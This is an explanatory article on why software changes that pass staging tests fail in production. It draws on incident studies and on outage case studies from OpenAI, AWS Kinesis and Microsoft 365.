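# Why Software Changes Pass Testing and Then Fail in Production

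## What is a staging environment, and what does passing there show?

A staging environment is a copy, usually partial, of a live software system, where teams install and test a change before releasing it to users. The live system that customers use is called the production environment, or production. Teams keep the two apart so that a mistake during testing doesn't harm customers. *Preproduction Deploys* (Carroll, Anand and Guo, 2021), by three engineers at the online-education company Coursera, traces this separation to the 1970s and 1980s, when companies had to test on physically separate machines.

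Staging catches many faults, but some changes pass every test there and then fail in production, and a number of large outages began this way. Organisations often publish post-incident reports (also called postmortems) that explain what went wrong, why, and what they plan to fix. These reports, along with a smaller body of academic studies, are the main evidence on what passing in staging does and does not show.

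### The parts of a live system

An online shop, for example, runs its programs on servers, which are computers that receive requests over a network and send back answers. A busy shop needs many servers working as one system, called a cluster, and a load balancer spreads incoming requests across them. Engineers divide large systems like this into a data plane, which handles users' requests, and a control plane, which manages the servers by starting them, placing programs on them and replacing any that fail.

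A customer's browser finds the shop through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a web address into the numeric address of a server. The shop stores its orders and prices in a database. It also keeps copies of frequently needed results in a cache, a fast temporary store, so the database doesn't have to repeat the same work.

A program's configuration is the group of settings it reads when it starts or while it runs, such as the address of the database or how many seconds to wait for a reply. A new setting can alter a program's behaviour as much as new code can, and teams often change the two separately.

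### One change on its way to production

Suppose a developer at the shop rewrites the code that calculates delivery charges. She runs it on her own machine, then sends it to a colleague for review. The next steps vary from company to company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing capacity to other businesses, has published an unusually detailed account of its own steps. Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, wrote it in 2020, and AWS (2021) reprinted it in a submission to the US standards agency NIST.

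After the review, an automated system builds the software, turning the source code into a package that a server can run. It also runs unit tests, which check small pieces of the program in isolation. The build has no network access at this point, so the unit tests typically replace outside services with mocks, stand-ins that return answers the developer wrote in advance. Unlike a real payment service, a mock can return a rare error on demand, which lets the developer check that the new code handles it.

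The package then moves through several test environments, which AWS teams call alpha, beta and gamma. In alpha and beta, integration tests exercise the assembled system through its real interfaces. For the shop, such a test might place an order and check that the delivery charge is correct. Gamma is the staging environment. It has the same deployment settings, monitoring and alarms as production, and it runs in several geographic regions. Even in gamma, the new version first goes to a single machine and runs beside the old version for perhaps half an hour or an hour. Some faults appear only when both versions are running, for instance when the new code writes data in a format that the old code cannot read.

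The change reaches production last, through a gradual rollout, a release in steps to a growing share of machines or users. The first small group is called the canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, describes the rest of the system as the control. Engineers compare error rates and delays in the two groups and stop the release if the canary does worse. At AWS, a single machine in a quiet region gets the new code first and serves at most about a tenth of that region's requests. The rest of the region follows, then a busy region, then several regions at a time. The system waits between steps (at least 12 hours after the first region) and automatically restores the previous version (a rollback) if an alarm goes off. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

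Customers may see nothing new even after new code is installed in production, because the code may be behind a feature flag, a switch that turns code on or off without installing a new version. AWS recommends deploying software with a feature off and then turning it on gradually, since the team can turn it off again without a rollback. Engineers therefore distinguish deploying code (installing it) from releasing it (letting it serve customers). Carroll and colleagues counted 1,243 deployments of Coursera's browser applications on one Monday in May 2021, but only 18 releases. A rollout that finishes with the flag off gives almost no evidence about the feature behind it, so part of the test has to wait until the flag is on. Turning the flag on is a second change, and AWS teams send flag changes through a pipeline with the same safety steps as code.

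### What a pass describes

Every test, from the developer's machine to the last region, runs the software under one combination of eight conditions: the code, its configuration, the size of the system, the traffic, the data, the date, the connected systems and the starting state. Staging uses the same code as production, but the other seven conditions differ to varying degrees.

| Part of the combination | Typically in staging | In production |
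|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Test addresses and limits, sometimes simpler components | Live settings, which operators adjust as they go |
| Size | A few servers | Up to many thousands |
| Traffic | Scripted requests, often few at a time | Many users at once, with daily peaks |
| Data | A small set of invented or altered records | Every record that customers have created, old and odd ones included |
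| Date | The day of the test | Every later day on which the software runs |
| Connected systems | A mixture of mocks, test versions and live services | Live services, which their owners keep changing |
| Starting state | Freshly installed and healthy | Long-running, or restarting after a failure |

A pass in staging shows that the code works with the other seven parts as they are in staging. The team wants to know whether it works with those parts as they are in production. The pass supports that conclusion only if none of the differences between the two environments changes how the code behaves. Environment parity is the degree to which staging matches production, and configuration drift refers to differences that build up over time between systems meant to be alike.

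Whether a difference between staging and production matters depends on the change, so the same staging environment can give strong evidence about one change and almost none about the next. If the developer corrects a spelling mistake on the checkout page, one server with three invented customers is an adequate test. If she changes how each server opens connections to the database, the number of servers matters a great deal, because the database has to handle the connections from all of them.

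Google's *Testing for Reliability* describes testing as a way to show "specific areas of equivalence" when something changes. The equivalence extends only as far as the test did. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, Graves uses the word fidelity for how closely a test reflects the real behaviour of the system, and notes that fidelity costs money. Charity Majors, a co-founder of the monitoring company Honeycomb, argued in *Testing in production* (2017) that each deployment to production tests a unique combination of code, software and environment, so some testing in production is unavoidable whether or not a team admits to it. In her view, even a perfect copy of yesterday's traffic could not predict tomorrow's.

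Graves also uses a deliberately crude calculation to show why connected systems are hard to test. Suppose a test replaces two services with stand-ins, and each has a 10% chance of matching the real service. The chance that at least one misleads the test is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 99%. Better stand-ins cause the same problem in larger numbers. With twenty, each with a 95% chance of matching, the risk is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The calculation overstates the risk for most changes because it treats the mismatches as independent and assumes that every mismatch matters. But the risk does grow with the number of stand-ins, which is why AWS teams let gamma call the production versions of other teams' services and use test versions only for the services they own.

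In *Failures and Fixes*, a study of thirty incidents, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) found three ways in which test environments fell short of production, and these apply across the entries in the table. First, test environments did not run at production's scale. Second, they did not run new code for long enough. In one incident, a release wrote more log messages than before and eventually filled the servers' disks, but this took longer than the team had spent testing. Third, they did not put the code into the abnormal conditions that production sometimes reaches. In another incident, some services stayed broken after a network failure ended, until engineers restarted them. A fault like this, which is already present in running software but harmless until particular conditions arise, is called a latent defect.

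Diligence alone probably won't remove the differences between staging and production. Carroll and colleagues say that even a staging environment cloned from all of production is in practice "far from perfect". Smaller firms have more basic trouble. For *Mitigating Configuration Differences Between Development and Production Environments*, Nazário, Bonifácio and Pinto (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners at different companies. Six still set configuration by hand, and only five called their current methods sufficient. The researchers recruited largely through personal contacts and social media, so the proportions are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

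### A fault that only one kind of cache could reveal

In one incident that Sillito and Kutomi collected, the inference failed because of a single difference between staging and production. The incident involved a cache, which can be local or distributed. A local cache sits in the memory of the server that uses it. A distributed cache sits on separate machines, and many servers share it over the network.

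Data cannot travel over a network in the form a program holds in memory. Before sending an object to a distributed cache, the program must convert it into a string of bytes, which is called serialization. To read the object back, the program must rebuild it from those bytes, which is called deserialization. A local cache can skip both steps because the object never leaves the machine.

The team in the incident deployed a release with a defect in deserialization. The test environment had only a local cache, so the tests never ran the faulty code. Production had a distributed cache, and reads from it began to fail. Each failure became a cache miss, meaning the cache could not answer the request and the service had to use a slower method. Misses and delays grew gradually. Errors from the failed reads appeared in the logs several hours before the delays crossed the threshold that alerted an engineer.

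The seven parts of *e* make the diagnosis simple. A single difference in configuration between the two environments explains the failure, without any difference in size, traffic, data or date. More test cases in the test environment would not have helped, because none of them could have reached the faulty lines. One small test server connected to a distributed cache would very probably have exposed the defect, even though a full-size copy of production with local caches would have missed it.

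The repair went wrong for a related reason. The engineer saw that the trouble had started after a deployment, rightly suspected the cache, and began a rollback. But the cache still held bad contents, which made the previous version look defective too. He was not confident enough to ignore the errors, so he abandoned the rollback. Hours after the incident began, the team fixed it with a corrected release. The old version had worked well in production while the cache was sound, but reinstalling it restored only the code and not the cache.

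The account comes from an interview, so it depends on an engineer's memory, and Sillito and Kutomi acknowledge that interviewees tended to choose notable incidents over routine ones. The case may not be typical, but it still demonstrates the mechanism, which any programmer could reproduce in an afternoon.

### What staging catches

Most faults are less particular than that one and do not depend on the seven parts that staging varies. If the new delivery code does not compile, it fails everywhere. If it adds the charge twice, it does so for three invented customers just as it does for three million real ones. Even a cheap, unrealistic environment will find such faults early.

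Installation faults are nearly as easy to find in staging. A package may lack a file, or a configuration file may contain a line that the program cannot read. Graves describes testing for such faults by starting the program with its configuration and seeing whether it crashes, which requires almost no data. Staging is also a good place to discover that two versions cannot run side by side, if the team leaves the old version running on some machines, as AWS does in gamma.

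Testing before release greatly benefits users. When a test stops a bad release before production, Google counts the time to repair as zero, because the fault never reaches anyone outside the company. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of faults that this testing removes. Majors informally estimates that it catches 80 to 90% of bugs for 10 to 20% of the effort. Her estimate carries some weight because she makes it in an essay where she urges companies to spend less on copies of production.

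According to Google, passing a test does not necessarily prove that a system is reliable, but failing one generally proves that it is not. There are exceptions to the second rule, and they matter particularly in staging. Large tests depend on more machines and software than small ones, and any of these can break on its own. In a shared staging environment, one team's test can also interfere with another's, as Graves points out. Like a pass, a failure in staging reflects one combination of conditions, so the engineer has to find out whether the new code or the environment caused it.

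## How often do outages trace back to differences between testing and production?

Nobody has measured this directly. Researchers would need a complete list of an organisation's outages and, for each one, would have to establish whether a change had passed its tests and which difference between testing and production let it through. Published studies instead sort outages by trigger, or bugs by how hard they were to find before release. The share that researchers blame on testing ranges from about a tenth to nearly all, mostly because they collected different data and asked different questions.

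### What sets outages off

Sillito and Kutomi studied thirty incidents. Eight engineers described fifteen of them in interviews of about an hour each. To find the other fifteen, the researchers shuffled the entries from ten public lists of post-incident reports and screened 584 before they had enough incidents with sufficient detail. They then classified each incident by the event that precipitated it.

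| Precipitating event | From interviews | From published reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment of code or configuration | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Usage beyond a scaling limit | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Failure of hardware or underlying software | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure change or maintenance | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Deployments triggered ten of the incidents, or a third, and two of those had little to do with new defects. In one, someone accidentally installed year-old settings. In the other, the installation failed halfway.

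Sillito and Kutomi judge that nearly all thirty incidents were at least partly failures of testing, but they include missing test cases as well as tests run under the wrong conditions. Going by their descriptions, fifteen of the thirty depended on something that a small, freshly installed test environment would probably lack. Thirteen of these ran into a limit on capacity, storage or numbering, one needed the daily peak in traffic, and one was the distributed-cache fault. Only four of the fifteen followed a deployment or an infrastructure change. In most of the others, usage grew until the system hit a limit, so there was often no new change to test in staging.

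*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examined all 112 high-severity incidents caused by software bugs at Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, over six months of 2018. These were about 40% of all the incidents in the period. Of the 112, 31% came from mistakes in detecting and handling errors, 21% from mismatches between two components in the format of the data they shared, 13% from timing faults, and 7% from wrong constants, such as an incorrect web address written into the code.

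The data-format bugs are the most clearly tied to the test environment. In one example, a service had always reported success and returned an empty list when a search found nothing. After an update, it returned a "not found" error instead, and the programs that relied on it broke. Those programs would still have passed their tests against a mock that gave the old response.

Figures from another company could look quite different, because Microsoft had already filtered out some types of bugs. Its engineers inject faults during testing and use specialised tools to look for timing errors. Liu and colleagues warn that their sample contains few or no bugs of the types that these tools eliminate. They saw only a handful of mistakes in configuration files, for example, although other researchers had found such mistakes to be common elsewhere.

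### What testing could have caught at Microsoft Teams

Ghosh and colleagues examined testing more directly in *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), a study of 152 high-severity incidents at Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting service. According to Satarin's (2023) talk on the paper, code bugs caused 27.0% of the incidents, configuration bugs 12.5% and deployment errors 13.2%. The remaining 47% or so began with failures in other services, infrastructure, databases, networks or authentication.

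The researchers recorded what kind of automation might have helped in each case. They chose testing for 31.6% of the incidents (about 48), with 25.7% labeled "manual test" and 5.9% labeled "config test". They also recorded the main lesson each team had drawn from the same incidents. That lesson was "improve testing" in only 9.9% of them (about 15), roughly two thirds fewer. The answer to either question was unclear in roughly a third of cases.

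In the Teams data, engineers resolved 47% of the configuration incidents by rolling back and 21% by correcting the setting. A rollback helps only if a recent change caused the problem, so the researchers infer that rigorous configuration tests could have found many of these faults. The inference is sensible, though it rests on about nine rollbacks in nineteen incidents.

Wang and colleagues, writing about the study for Microsoft, also recommend more testing for causes that are hard to monitor. The evidence for this is weaker. Code bugs caused 70% of the incidents that no monitor covered, but there were only about thirteen such incidents.

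### Faults that tests were unlikely to find

A team can miss a bug because it tested badly or because no reasonable test would have found it. Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these two causes in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*. They inspected 567 bug reports from users of OpenOffice, the web-content system Nuxeo and three extensions to the programming tool Eclipse, and studied 119 in detail. They attributed 36 of the 119 bugs to weak testing and judged the other 83, or 70%, to be inherently hard to find before release.

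Some bugs were hard to catch in testing because they depended on conditions that nobody had documented, such as one that appeared when a folder's name ended in a space. Far more were hard to catch because so many combinations were possible. In OpenOffice, text in brackets vanished when a user changed a paragraph to bold italics, but only if the paragraph was in the Verdana font. The developers could have run that test in seconds if they had thought of it. Only two of the 83 bugs depended on conditions that developers could not have created before release, because both involved other software that did not yet exist.

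The 70% therefore mostly reflects how hard the bugs were to anticipate, rather than how far the test environment fell short. The environment still played some part, since 78% of the hard bugs involved something outside the program, such as a particular file or operating system. The researchers had to decide what a reasonable tester would have tried, and another team might have decided differently. They also studied desktop and web applications, where a failure usually affects one user at a time, so the figure is weak evidence about outages of large services.

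*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared escaped bugs with caught ones on a much larger scale. The study collected 7,128 bugs that had escaped into released versions of open-source programs in C, C++ and Java, and 186,392 that developers had caught earlier. These counts cannot be used to calculate an escape rate, although escaped bugs make up 3.7% of the total. The researchers inferred when each bug was found from labels and wording in the bug report. For example, they took the heading "steps to reproduce" as a sign that a user had found the bug, and a mention of a failed test as a sign that a developer had. They discarded reports with conflicting signals or none, which was sensible for their purpose but means that the two totals do not describe all bugs. When they checked 400 classifications by hand, 3% were wrong, an error rate nearly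 as large as the 3.7% share of escaped bugs.

The researchers matched the escaped bugs with an equal number of caught bugs from the same projects and compared the two groups on 44 measures of the surrounding code and its history. The age of the function differed most. If one picks an escaped bug and a caught bug at random, the escaped one is in the older function about 81% of the time in C and C++, and about 69% of the time in Java. Size and complexity made little difference.

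Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that old code accumulates unwritten assumptions, and that a new change can violate one of them without failing any test. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Part of the age gap would probably exist anyway, because a bug can escape only from code that has already shipped, while many caught bugs are in code that developers have just written.

### Most failures fit on three machines

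*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 serious failures, drawn at random from the bug trackers of five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. The researchers worked through the reports, logs and code for all of them and reproduced 73 themselves. Three machines or fewer were enough to trigger 98% of the failures, which suggests that the smaller size of a staging environment rarely explains why testing missed them. A unit test could reproduce 77%, and 74% were deterministic, meaning that the right sequence of events would always cause them.

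One failure in the Hadoop Distributed File System shows how something so small can go unnoticed in testing. The system cuts files into blocks and stores copies of each block on several machines, and a coordinating machine tracks the copies.

1. A user uploads a block while only one storage machine is running. The coordinator gives the block version number 100 and queues it for copying.
2. The user adds data to the block. The storage machine raises the version to 101, but the queue still holds 100.
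3. A second storage machine starts. The coordinator asks the first machine to send it version 100. The first machine now has only version 101, so it refuses, and it goes on refusing.

The block stays on a single machine, and if that machine's disk fails, the data are lost. Developers had surely tested uploading, appending and adding a machine many times, but the failure required all three events in that order, with no copy made in between. Across the sample, 77% of failures required more than one event, and in 88% of those the order mattered.

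A rough calculation shows why nobody had tried this sequence. Yuan and colleagues name eight types of triggering event, such as starting a service or losing contact with a machine, which give 8³ = 512 ordered sequences of three. If each type had just ten variants, depending on which file or machine it affected, there would be 80³ = 512,000. Someone writing tests in advance must choose among all of them, while an engineer investigating a failure has to recreate only one, and the logs usually help identify it. The logs contained every triggering event in 84% of the failures, although even a minimal reproduction typically printed more than 800 messages.

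The results of Gazzola and Yuan are therefore compatible. Gazzola and colleagues asked whether a tester could reasonably have thought of the failure, while Yuan and colleagues asked how much equipment it takes to reproduce a failure. In Gazzola's data, bugs that were hard to find often took few steps to trigger. Of the 70 such bugs whose steps could be counted, 54 needed three or fewer once the program was in the vulnerable state.

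These sequences occur in production without anyone choosing them. Jim Kleewein, a senior Microsoft engineer, writes in his introduction to the article by Wang and colleagues that "one in a billion" events are commonplace at Microsoft's scale. The services he describes handle billions of transactions a second, so an event with those odds would occur every second or so. Yuan and colleagues similarly note that large clusters run more varied work and encounter more kinds of fault, so failures are more likely to appear there even when three machines would have been enough to produce them.

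Some failures do need conditions that a three-machine test lacks. These include bugs that appear only at large scale and metastable failures, which are overloads that sustain themselves after the triggering event has ended. Yuan's sample may underrepresent these failures because it came from software bug trackers. It also misses many misconfigurations, which users tend to report in discussion forums instead. The sample covers only data systems, and online services also use much other software.

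Yuan and colleagues also found failures that testers could have prevented without guessing the sequence. In 48 of the 198 cases, all or most users lost access or data. Of these, 92% began with an error that the software detected but handled incorrectly. The error-handling code was sometimes empty or contained only a developer's note to finish it later. In 58% of the 48 cases, a simple check of that code would have exposed the fault. Testers can start from the error-handling code and force the error to occur, without knowing what would cause it in production.

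The evidence for this finding goes beyond hindsight. The researchers wrote Aspirator, a program that searches source code for three of these patterns, and ran it on nine systems. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the problems it reported. *Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems* (2019) also supports the finding, since a tester could trigger 40% of the error-handling bugs it covers by simulating the right conditions while the system was in a simple state.

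### What the samples leave out

These studies include only outages that somebody considered important enough to write down. Like the interviews, published reports lean towards notable incidents, because companies mostly write up the significant ones. Sillito and Kutomi found that most public reports explain the cause and the repair, because the aim is often to reassure users, but leave out how engineers detected and investigated the problem.

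Internal records have gaps too. Ghosh and colleagues dropped about 35% of the Teams incidents because the post-incident reports were incomplete. If teams write fuller reports about unusual failures, the remaining sample overrepresents those failures. *Incidents*, based on an engineer's study of several hundred incidents at his company in late 2018, concludes that the cumulative cost of frequent small incidents can far exceed that of the rare dramatic ones.

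Hindsight affects the causes that people assign to outages. One outage in Sillito and Kutomi's sample began with a memory leak that took two defects to cause. A shared piece of software kept using a variable after a request had finished, and a new setting let requests run longer than the team intended. Sillito and Kutomi's table lists this as a deployment because the new setting arrived last, but someone else could fairly call it a latent defect or a gap in testing. Once investigators know the cause, they can nearly always describe a test that would have found it, which is one reason to treat "nearly all" as an upper limit.

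The largest omission in these studies is a count of the failures that staging caught. Without it, the share of outages due to environmental differences is easy to misread, because better staging can raise that share. Suppose a team introduces 100 faults, of which 80 would appear in any environment and 20 only in production. If staging catches 40 of the 80, 60 faults reach customers and a third of them are due to the environment. If staging catches 76 of the 80, only 24 faults reach customers, but 83% of them are due to the environment.

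### Which frequencies hold up

The 98% figure from Yuan and colleagues is the best supported, because they sampled at random from a defined population. Its margin of error, about seven percentage points, hardly affects the conclusion that reproducing serious bugs in distributed data systems rarely requires a large test cluster. That conclusion can't be extended to overloads or to outages in general.

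The Microsoft studies suggest that bugs in code cause a minority of serious incidents at a well-tested cloud service, about 40% at Azure and 27% at Teams, although the researchers used different categories. The share could easily be higher at a company with weaker testing.

In half of the thirty incidents that Sillito and Kutomi studied through interviews and reports, testing lacked the size, load or running time of production. This establishes that such gaps are common in notable outages, but not that they contribute to half of all outages, because Sillito and Kutomi chose incidents for their detail and did not try to estimate a rate. There is no basis for a general percentage of outages due to differences between staging and production. To calculate a meaningful one, a company would have to record the faults that each stage of testing caught and trace every production incident, including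 small ones, back through the same stages.

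## Why does a change that works on a small test system fail at full size?

Overloads depend on size more than most failures do. They are probably rare in the sample that Yuan and colleagues studied, where three machines were nearly always enough to reproduce a failure. A change can run correctly on twenty machines for a week and then stop two thousand machines within an hour. This can happen even if none of the programs contains a mistake that a functional test would find. Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes about outages, makes this point in *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up*, on his blog Surfing Complexity. He uses the word "saturation" to mean that some part of a system has reached the limit of what it can handle.

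A small test can miss saturation because resource use grows faster than the number of machines, because the system reaches a fixed limit only beyond a certain size, or because many processor cores compete for something only one can use at a time.

### Costs that grow with the square of the size

Suppose every machine in a cluster runs a monitoring program, and each copy queries the control plane once a minute for a list of everything running in the cluster. Adding machines increases the number of requests and makes each list longer. With N machines there are N requests a minute, each requiring work proportional to N, so the total work grows as N × N.

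Suppose the load that requests place on a cluster's control plane grows with the square of the number of machines. Twenty machines then create 20 × 20 = 400 units of work, and 2,000 machines create 2,000 × 2,000 = 4,000,000, so a cluster 100 times larger creates 10,000 times the load. If the control plane has the same capacity at both sizes and the requests use 0.1% of it at 20 machines, they would need ten times its full capacity at 2,000.

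| Machines | Load if it grew in proportion to machines | Load if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 1% | 10% |
| 632 | 3.2% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 1,000% |

An engineer who measured a load of 0.1% of the control plane's capacity in staging and scaled it up in proportion would expect 10% in production and approve the change. The actual load would be ten times the control plane's capacity, and a cluster of about 632 machines would already use all of it. Larger clusters often have more powerful control planes, which raises the size at which they fail, but capacity would have to grow with the square of the number of machines to keep up with the load.

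Two small tests can reveal load that grows with the square of the number of machines, because doubling the cluster from 20 machines to 40 would quadruple it. But the engineer has to measure the right component, and a rise in load from 0.1% to 0.4% is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes how a monitoring change disrupted every OpenAI product for more than four hours in December 2024. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, a system that places programs on machines and restarts them when they fail. The change overloaded the Kubernetes API servers, the part of the control plane that receives instructions from engineers and programs.

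The change was a new telemetry service that would collect measurements about the Kubernetes control planes, part of an OpenAI effort to improve reliability. On 10 December engineers installed it in a staging cluster, where it worked as expected. They worried mainly that it would take processor time and memory from other programs on the same machines, so they checked both in all clusters. Nobody estimated how much work it would create for the API servers.

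The service's configuration made every machine in a cluster run resource-intensive operations on the API servers, and each operation used more resources in a larger cluster. This matches the illustration, although OpenAI gives neither the size of the staging cluster nor the exact rate at which resource use grew. The next day, in Pacific time, events went as follows.

1. At 2:23 pm engineers merged the change, and the deployment pipeline started.
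2. From 2:51 pm the change reached the production clusters. In the large ones, thousands of machines began the expensive operations at once, and the control plane failed in most of them.
3. Customers noticed nothing at first, because the data plane can run largely without the control plane. But OpenAI's services used DNS to find one another, and DNS inside Kubernetes depends on the API servers. Each machine kept a cache of recent DNS answers, so the services went on using addresses that were old but still correct.
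4. Over about twenty minutes the cached answers expired. Services could no longer find one another, and the machines all sent their DNS questions again, which added to the load on the control plane.
5. Alerts fired at 3:13 pm. At 3:16 pm the first customers felt the effects and engineers identified the cause. The rollout finished at 3:20 pm, and the damage peaked at 3:40 pm.

In its narrative, OpenAI says it deployed the change at 3:12 pm, but its timeline shows the change reaching clusters from 2:51 pm. The earlier time fits better with a twenty-minute delay before the first failures.

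The rollout pipeline monitored the health of the services, which was misleading because cached addresses kept the services healthy while the control planes beneath them were failing. OpenAI acknowledges that the process did not monitor the clusters themselves well enough.

Engineers identified the cause within minutes but couldn't remove the telemetry service, because deleting it required the Kubernetes control plane, which the service had made unreachable. They simultaneously shrank the clusters to reduce the load, blocked network access to the administrative interface to stop new resource-heavy requests, and gave the API servers more resources. Together these steps restored their access. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm, 80 minutes after they had identified the cause, and the last at 7:38 pm. Some clusters took longer because many services tried to download what they needed at the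 same moment, which hit other limits.

OpenAI promised five repairs:

- gradual rollouts for all infrastructure changes, with monitoring of the clusters as well as the services
- tests that deliberately cut the data plane off from the control plane, and tests that release bad changes on purpose to check that OpenAI's systems detect and reverse them
- an emergency way to reach the API servers under any conditions
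- less dependence of the data plane on the control plane, especially for DNS
- better caching and limits on downloads during startup, with regular practice in replacing a whole cluster quickly

Most of these measures are meant to limit the damage when another bad change reaches production, and none of them is a larger staging cluster.

Hochstein doubts that a canary can prevent failures that occur only under full load. In this outage, the result would have depended on where the canary was deployed. Putting the new service on a few machines in each cluster would have added almost no work for the API servers, but putting it on every machine in one large cluster would very probably have made the control plane there fail. Engineers could then have stopped with only that cluster damaged, provided they watched the API servers or waited until the DNS cache had expired before continuing.

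### Limits that a small system never reaches

Quadratic growth can be measured on a small system, but a hard limit is harder to notice in advance because a system just below it can behave perfectly. Suppose each server in the online shop opens 20 connections to a database that accepts at most 5,000. Two servers in staging use 40 connections, and 250 servers in production use all 5,000 without trouble, but a 251st server running the same code cannot connect.

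Amazon Kinesis, an AWS service that collects streams of data for other programs, reached such a limit and failed on 25 November 2020, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020). Kinesis has a front layer of many thousands of servers that check requests and pass them to the machines holding the data. Each front server keeps a map of which machines hold which data, built partly from messages exchanged with the other front servers. It runs a separate thread, a strand of work that the operating system schedules independently, for every other server in the layer, so a layer of N servers needs about N threads on each server.

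AWS finished adding a fairly small number of servers at 3:47 am Pacific time that morning. As the existing servers opened threads to the new ones, every server in the layer exceeded the thread limit in its operating system settings. The servers could no longer complete their maps, so they couldn't route requests. The first alarms came at 5:15 am, but engineers didn't confirm the cause until 9:39 am, partly because the new capacity was only one of several possible causes.

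This change added servers but no new code. It exposed a latent defect in the combination of the existing thread design and the operating system limit. In a staging copy with fifty servers, each would have needed about fifty threads, so tests could have run for years without a failure. Anyone who knew the design could have calculated the limit without a test.

AWS removed the added servers and then had to restart the rest. It chose not to raise the thread limit during the outage because it had not tested the effects of a higher one. It could not restart all the servers at once because a starting server needs processor time to build its map. Requests that arrive too soon compete for that time, so the server can appear unhealthy and drop out again. AWS brought back a few hundred servers an hour, and Kinesis returned to normal at 10:23 pm, about 17 hours after the first alarms.

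One repair was to use larger servers. Because each would have more processing power, AWS would need fewer of them, and each would run fewer threads. AWS also added alarms for thread use and sped up work on dividing the front layer into independent cells, so that the number of threads would depend on the size of a cell.

### Locks and processor cores

Larger servers can make a different kind of saturation worse. A modern processor has many cores that can work at the same time. When several cores need to change the same data, the program protects it with a lock that only one core can hold at a time, so the others have to wait. Engineers call this waiting lock contention.

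A test on a small server can miss a bottleneck caused by a lock, which only one core can hold at a time, because the server may have too few cores to reach the lock's limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each request needs 1 millisecond of ordinary work, which any core can do, and 0.05 milliseconds during which a core holds the lock. The server can then handle at most 20,000 requests a second, however many cores it has.

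| | 8-core test server | 64-core production server |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a second | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Processor time in use | 26% | 26% |
| Time the lock is held | 10% | 80% |
| Time the lock is held after 30% more traffic | 13% | 104%, which is impossible |

Both servers receive the same amount of traffic per core, and an engineer looking at processor use would think both had spare capacity. With 30% more traffic, the small server barely changes, but requests on the large one arrive faster than the lock can let them through, so the queue keeps growing. In practice the lock often gets slower as well. Waiting cores may check it repeatedly, which uses up processor time, and moving the protected data between cores takes longer when more cores are trying to use it. A large server's throughput can then fall well below the 20,000 ceiling.

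If only some requests need the lock, such as those that open a new connection, an increase in their share of traffic can also saturate it, even when the total number of requests stays the same.

### Microsoft 365, 12 to 14 November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a set of online office services that includes Teams and the email system Exchange Online. Users' requests first pass through network gateways, groups of servers that receive connections and forward them to the right service. On 12 November 2026 the gateway for Exchange Online failed around the world. In its final post-incident report, dated 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributes the failure to a latent defect in Windows that was specific to a configuration Exchange Online used and was not present in standard installations.

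Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive vice-president in charge of these products, gave an early explanation of the defect on 16 November, which ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reprinted at length. The defect came from a fix for the gateway servers that Microsoft began installing in July. The fix went out gradually over several weeks, with no sign of trouble, and then ran worldwide for more than three months. Under some kinds of load, however, the new code caused lock contention inside an internal process. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), this used up processor time and memory on newer servers until they stopped responding.

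Microsoft had run load tests, which send large amounts of artificial traffic to a system to see how it performs. Lamanna gave two reasons why they missed the defect. The test labs had a different mix of traffic, and they tended to use weaker servers with fewer cores, while the contention gets worse with more cores. The labs differed from production in the type of machine as well as the number, so even a lab with thousands of the old servers could have missed the defect.

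Three conditions then coincided. El Cronista reports that at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, an automated system moved Teams traffic from its usual gateway to the one that also served Exchange Online. Microsoft keeps two separate gateway systems so that services can switch between them, and Lamanna described the move as part of normal operations. The move added load and changed the mix of traffic. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* quotes Microsoft's preliminary report as saying that "isolated server failures began in some regions during this period". These failures were a warning several hours before the main failure.

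The second condition was that nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Lamanna's post attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The cause matters for testing because a team can plan a load test around its own maintenance schedule more easily than around an accident. The third condition was the daily peak in North American traffic.

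Microsoft had spare capacity, and Lamanna said losing 14% of the servers had no effect on its own. If the remaining 86% take over all the work, each server has about 16% more to do (1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16). In the lock illustration, that would take the large server from 16,000 requests a second to about 18,600, which the lock could still handle. Another 10% from Teams would take it to about 20,500, more than the lock could handle. The illustration's numbers are invented, but they show how two increases that are each harmless alone can together cause a failure. According to the final report, the combination would have been "within normal operating parameters" without the defect.

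The outage began at 16:20 UTC, about fifteen hours after the Teams move, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management moved its users to healthy servers. This usually protects customers, but here each transfer pushed the remaining servers closer to failing from the same defect. Lamanna wrote in a post covered by Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* that in less than two hours the defect had spread through the fleet and more than 80% of servers were unresponsive. El Cronista's summary of the final report applies the 80% to servers in North America, so the worldwide share at the peak is less certain.

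The gateway was also divided into thousands of separate units of capacity, grouped into regions, to contain such a failure, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. These divisions failed to isolate the damage because of what Lamanna called a separate issue.

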